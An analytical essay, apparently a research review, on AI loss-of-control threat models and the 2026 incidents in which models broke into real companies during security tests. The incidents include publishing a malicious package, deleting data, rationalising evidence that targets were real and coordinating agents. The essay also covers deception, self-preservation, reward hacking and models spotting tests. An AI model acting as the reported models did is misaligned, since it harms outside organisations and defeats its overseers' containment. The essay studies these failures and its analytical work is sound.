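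The danger comes when systems make decisions that people dislike and cannot correct. Reliance alone is not enough, since people already rely completely on electricity and few would say they have lost control to it. If the benefits programs had been easy to change, the council could have relied on them and still got what it wanted. Defenders of this threat model therefore have to explain why companies and governments would neglect to keep their systems correctable. One reason is cost, since idle backup staff are an obvious target for budget cuts. Democratic governments could still require backup staff, as many countries require banks to hold reserves.

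Widespread use doesn't prove that people are losing control either. Bengio and colleagues report that people have adopted AI faster than the personal computer, though probably fewer than 10% use it across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Someone can ask a chatbot for recipes every week without giving up any important decision. Better evidence would be how long organisations could work without their AI systems and how often officials overrule them. The safety report classes risks to human autonomy as systemic and treats them separately from loss of control, which fits the idea that this harm can occur without any one system malfunctioning.

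Denying that AGI is possible or meaningful barely weakens this argument. If Landgrebe and Smith are right that machines will always handle unusual cases badly, careful organisations will hand over less work, but careless ones may hand it over anyway and leave people with worse decisions. Hype could speed this up by persuading managers to dismiss staff before the replacement is ready. If adoption is slow, people have longer to notice what is happening, but they could also forget how they used to do the work in that time.

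### The three threat models compared

The table shows how the five critiques affect the restated arguments. "Weakened" means the critique gives a reason to think at least one premise is less likely, and "defeated" would mean the argument no longer works.

| Critique | Takeover by APS systems | Runaway AI research | Passive loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is ill-defined | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
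| Nothing is general | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| AGI cannot be built | Weakened, if the argument also covers tasks that bring power | Weakened, but only for full automation | Untouched |
| AGI is not a milestone | Weakened: slow adoption and limits on access allow more time to respond | Weakened: research needs computing power and data | Untouched: the harm spreads through gradual adoption |
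| AGI talk is ideology or marketing | Weakened: the probabilities may reflect a like-minded community | Weakened: companies supply much of the evidence | Untouched |

No cell in the table contains "defeated", partly because restating the threat models removes the claims that the critiques defeat most easily. A threat model that required an AI to solve every possible problem would fail, since no finite system can. So would one that used executives' predictions of AGI as its only evidence that catastrophe was near. The table is not a defence of either claim.

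A threat model that is unaffected by the arguments against AGI can still be wrong for other reasons. For example, better monitoring might prevent a takeover, and strict rules about human staff might prevent passive loss of control.

### What restatement costs

Replacing "AGI" with particular capabilities starts a new disagreement about which capabilities are enough for danger. Carlsmith deliberately includes systems that might not be very threatening. He says he has yet to hear of a good threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger, and he doubts that one exists. His preferred stricter standard is machines that can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. This standard is close to the "high-level machine intelligence" in Grace and colleagues' survey, and it brings back much of the AGI concept that the restatement removed.

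A list of capabilities can also miss dangerous combinations. Ten abilities can form 1,023 sets, including the ten that contain a single ability, and a developer that tests each ability alone has checked only those ten. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* points out that gaps in a system's abilities may not protect anyone, since an AI that cannot solve a Rubik's Cube can pay somebody to do it. The article concludes that anyone trying to control AI by limiting its capabilities has to identify every set that would give it enough strategic power, which is very demanding.

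Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed measuring a system's full profile of abilities. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) call current models "jagged" because the models match experts at some hard tasks and fail at others that most people find easy. A profile shows these differences better than a single verdict on whether a model is AGI. A profile still depends on good tests, and Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed.

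Terms that replace "AGI" can be just as vague. For example, the word "advanced" in Carlsmith's definition leaves room for dispute about whether APS systems already exist. In 2026 AI settled mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, so someone could argue that it already outperforms the best humans at one kind of scientific research. But Carlsmith requires a system that can almost fully automate the tasks in question, and OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI staff give them. Proving theorems also brings much less power than designing weapons or running a company, and how much power any skill brings will change as technology does.

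People could therefore argue about "APS" almost as they argue about "AGI". But they would at least be arguing about abilities that matter to a takeover, such as planning a cyberattack from beginning to end, and could ignore irrelevant ones, such as making coffee.

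## Harmful behaviour in systems whose generality is disputed

Investigators can establish what an AI system did without deciding whether it is AGI. In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that their models had broken into the computers of real organisations during security tests. People disagree about whether any of these models is AGI, but such events can still be evidence for a threat model that names specific properties. It is harder to judge how strongly they support it, because in most cases human error gave the models access they were not supposed to have.

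### Four incidents at Anthropic

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack on July 21, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. It published its findings on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and reported that a wider search of about 481 million transcripts had found no others as severe.

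All four happened during "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a player breaks into a computer to find a hidden piece of information. Irregular, a security testing company, had built the exercises around fictional targets. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and did not specify which systems were off limits. However, a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open. As is usual in these tests, the models ran without the safeguards that stop customers from using Claude for hacking.

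| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, in four separate runs; downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed the exercise included it |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, a public software repository; 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one to enter a security company's database | Explained the signs away as parts of a simulation |
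| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real, and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |

### Why Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. By September, the company thought it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote, and it judged the behaviour misaligned. It attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and to recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could harm someone.

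The Mythos 5 case worried Anthropic most. Early on, the model wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet it had reached was fake, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence separately to fresh copies of the same model to find out whether the evidence had been too subtle. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so only about 1% of the time.

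Anthropic also replayed the incident from just before the model committed to the upload, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it continued to act outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, much as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the computer was on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays. The results are limited because another AI model graded the replays and supplied some of the responses, but they are better evidence than the model's own account of why it acted.

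Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the exercise. The company had wanted Claude to find the hidden information, but not to attack strangers in the process. This is misalignment in the means a system uses, a narrower fault than the hidden, lasting goals in the takeover that Ngo and colleagues describe.

Anthropic assessed its own models, so outsiders have reason to be cautious about its findings. In Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, the analyst Chirag Mehta mocked the July disclosure as a boast that Anthropic had hacked more companies than OpenAI. The September assessment is harder to dismiss as advertising because it is much less flattering. Anthropic has also published the Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to let METR investigate for at least eight weeks.

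### Similar cases at Meta and Google

Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had exploited a security flaw in another company's service during a test. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Irregular said that Anthropic had already disclosed the same problem, and that Meta's case was not a "sandbox escape", meaning the model had not broken out of a sealed environment.

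A similar case involving Google emerged in September. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Gemini models hacked three companies in May, also in a test run by Irregular, and reportedly took no information. *Google Ai* (Hunt, 2026) says Gemini later stopped by itself. *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (Irish Times, 2026) reports that Google learned of the hacks at the end of July and did not think it had to disclose them publicly.

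*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular describes the breaches at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as a single issue. The breaches are therefore not four independent demonstrations that companies fail to contain their models, though they are more independent as evidence about the models themselves, because different companies trained them.

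OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face through a previously unknown software flaw, not through a connection left open by mistake. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe agents that used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack. About 1,200 agents used the board and roughly 700 attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). AI agents can therefore coordinate an attack, although Anthropic found no coordination in its own incidents.

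The other case came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions after the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

### The October 2026 review of the evidence

Before these incidents, most evidence about loss of control came from experiments. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic appraisal of those experiments. It assesses how good the evidence is for each of eight properties taken from published threat models, including those of Carlsmith and of Ngo and colleagues. The assessment did not require deciding whether any system was AGI, and it treats generality only as one of four aspects of agency.

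They selected 19 studies from existing surveys and from online searches up to August 2025. They favoured influential studies that discussed loss of control explicitly, and mostly left out those that tested a single model. Three of them then rated each study on whether the test measures the property it claims to measure, whether it covers the whole property, and whether the result would hold outside the experiment.

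The possible answers were "reasonable", "proceed with caution" and "insufficient", and a majority vote settled disagreements. A single "insufficient" answer made a study's evidence "speculative". Otherwise, the evidence for or against the property counted as weak if most answers were "proceed with caution" and strong if most were "reasonable". Some studies covered several properties, so there were 25 judgements in all.

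| Property | Judgements | Verdict | Verdict with stricter or more lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting independently) | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (making and maintaining copies of itself) | 2 | Speculative | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning a goal that fits training but not later use) | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
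| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting a badly specified reward) | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation (resisting shutdown) | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible to weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible to highly plausible |

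Uuk and colleagues summarise the case for loss of control as "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the event. Most of the studies found signs of the dangerous property they looked for, but usually in artificial settings. In the deception experiments, for example, researchers had often strongly prompted the model to pursue a goal that deception would serve. No study was rated "reasonable" on whether its result would hold outside the experiment. Only one study was good enough to count as strong evidence, and its result counted against situational awareness.

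The review's modest verdict is credible partly because two likely biases would have favoured a stronger one. According to the review, influential studies tend to have striking results. Three of its six authors are also affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published Aguirre's case against building AGI.

The review's labels are coarse, however. It gives goal misgeneralisation, based on one study, the same label as strategic deception, based on seven. The review also leaves out passive loss of control and does not estimate how the eight properties would interact, since nobody has a tested model of that. It covers only models released up to mid-2025, which were much weaker than those of late 2026.

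Unlike these experiments, the incidents of 2026 involved real companies. Claude and Gemini broke into them, which shows that reckless hacking can happen outside a simulation. But the incidents weren't designed as experiments, and they differed in too many ways for a fair comparison between models.

### Misaligned models or a badly run test?

The incidents support several premises in threat models, whatever one thinks of AGI. Current models can break into real companies, at least poorly defended ones, since Claude used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. They will sometimes do serious harm while pursuing an ordinary task. And a developer can fail to discover this before release, as Anthropic did when its checks did not reveal misalignment this severe.

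Anthropic's account of how it trained Mythos 5 is also relevant to Carlsmith's premise that developers have strong incentives to deploy risky systems. The company trained one version with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. It released a version trained without them, because employees found that version much more usable and safety tests showed only a slight difference. Anthropic now considers removing the exercises a mistake, but the mistake did not require anyone to be careless about safety.

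Many security specialists would blame the way models are tested and contained rather than the models themselves. Ross McKerchar, in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, called the Hugging Face breach "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and drew the same lessons from Anthropic's first three incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* similarly describes a problem in how companies obtain their tests, not four separate failures by models. Anthropic believes none of its incidents would have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

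There is also evidence that developers can correct the behaviour. Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise and ran each model through it 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Their rates are still high, though an AI auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

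The misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet, but not what they did there, which is a separate problem. Claude's internal research model had the same kind of open connection as Mythos 5 and stopped when it recognised that its target was real. That may have been luck, since it carried on in most replays. In the British test, the internet access was intentional.

People were also slow to notice these errors. PyPI's automatic defences removed the malicious package within an hour, but the first two victims Anthropic reached had not detected the intrusions. Anthropic did not find the January break-in by the early version of Opus 4.6 until August. The companies took corrective action once they knew, but Anthropic started looking only because of OpenAI's disclosure.

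Both explanations are therefore partly right, because people failed to contain the models and the models behaved badly once outside containment. The explanations would conflict only if each incident had a single cause. There is now good support for the premise that a capable system may use harmful means when its containment fails, and this premise doesn't depend on any definition of AGI.

Other premises receive much less support. The takeover that Ngo and colleagues describe requires situational awareness, but Mythos 5 misjudged its circumstances during a test, and its developers could read the transcript. The misjudgement fits the review's doubts about situational awareness, and the case also shows that a system can do harm without it.

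### The limits of inferring catastrophe

These incidents can't show how often models behave this way. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. That rate doesn't measure how likely Claude is to attack a real company when it has the opportunity, because it may never have reached the internet in most of those runs. Published cases are also not a random sample. METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

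The incidents also do not show that the harm would grow into a catastrophe. Anthropic calls them "warning shots" because a more capable system with the same faults could do more damage. That is a good reason to fix the faults. But whether the danger grows depends on whether capabilities improve faster than alignment and security, which a handful of cases from one year cannot establish. A stolen database is also far less serious than the permanent loss of human control. A threat model that connects the two has to explain why systems would keep gaining power after people discovered what they were doing.

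The absence of a disaster is weak evidence too. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". METR said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Two months earlier, an early version had broken into outside systems during a test, and nobody had noticed. The intrusion was far from catastrophic, so it does not refute METR's judgement, but it shows that a model can cause an incident without anyone reporting it.

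The incidents are weakest as evidence that an AI could keep power against determined opposition. The victims Anthropic reached did not know they were under attack, and no one was trying to take back control while the models worked. Mythos 5 was also fairly easy to stop when someone intervened. In replays where a message reminded it which systems were in scope, it stopped immediately 90% of the time, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more steps since the reminder. Losing track of an instruction so quickly makes a model unreliable, but it is not an attempt to keep control. The incidents therefore provide little evidence of how a system that did resist would fare against people disconnecting servers, cancelling passwords and warning one another.

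Better evidence on this point will be hard to get. Uuk and colleagues note that a fully realistic test of the most dangerous properties may be impossible to run responsibly. Researchers can put a model in a sealed network and see whether it resists being switched off, but the network contains none of the real money, allies or spare computers that a system would need to hold on to power.
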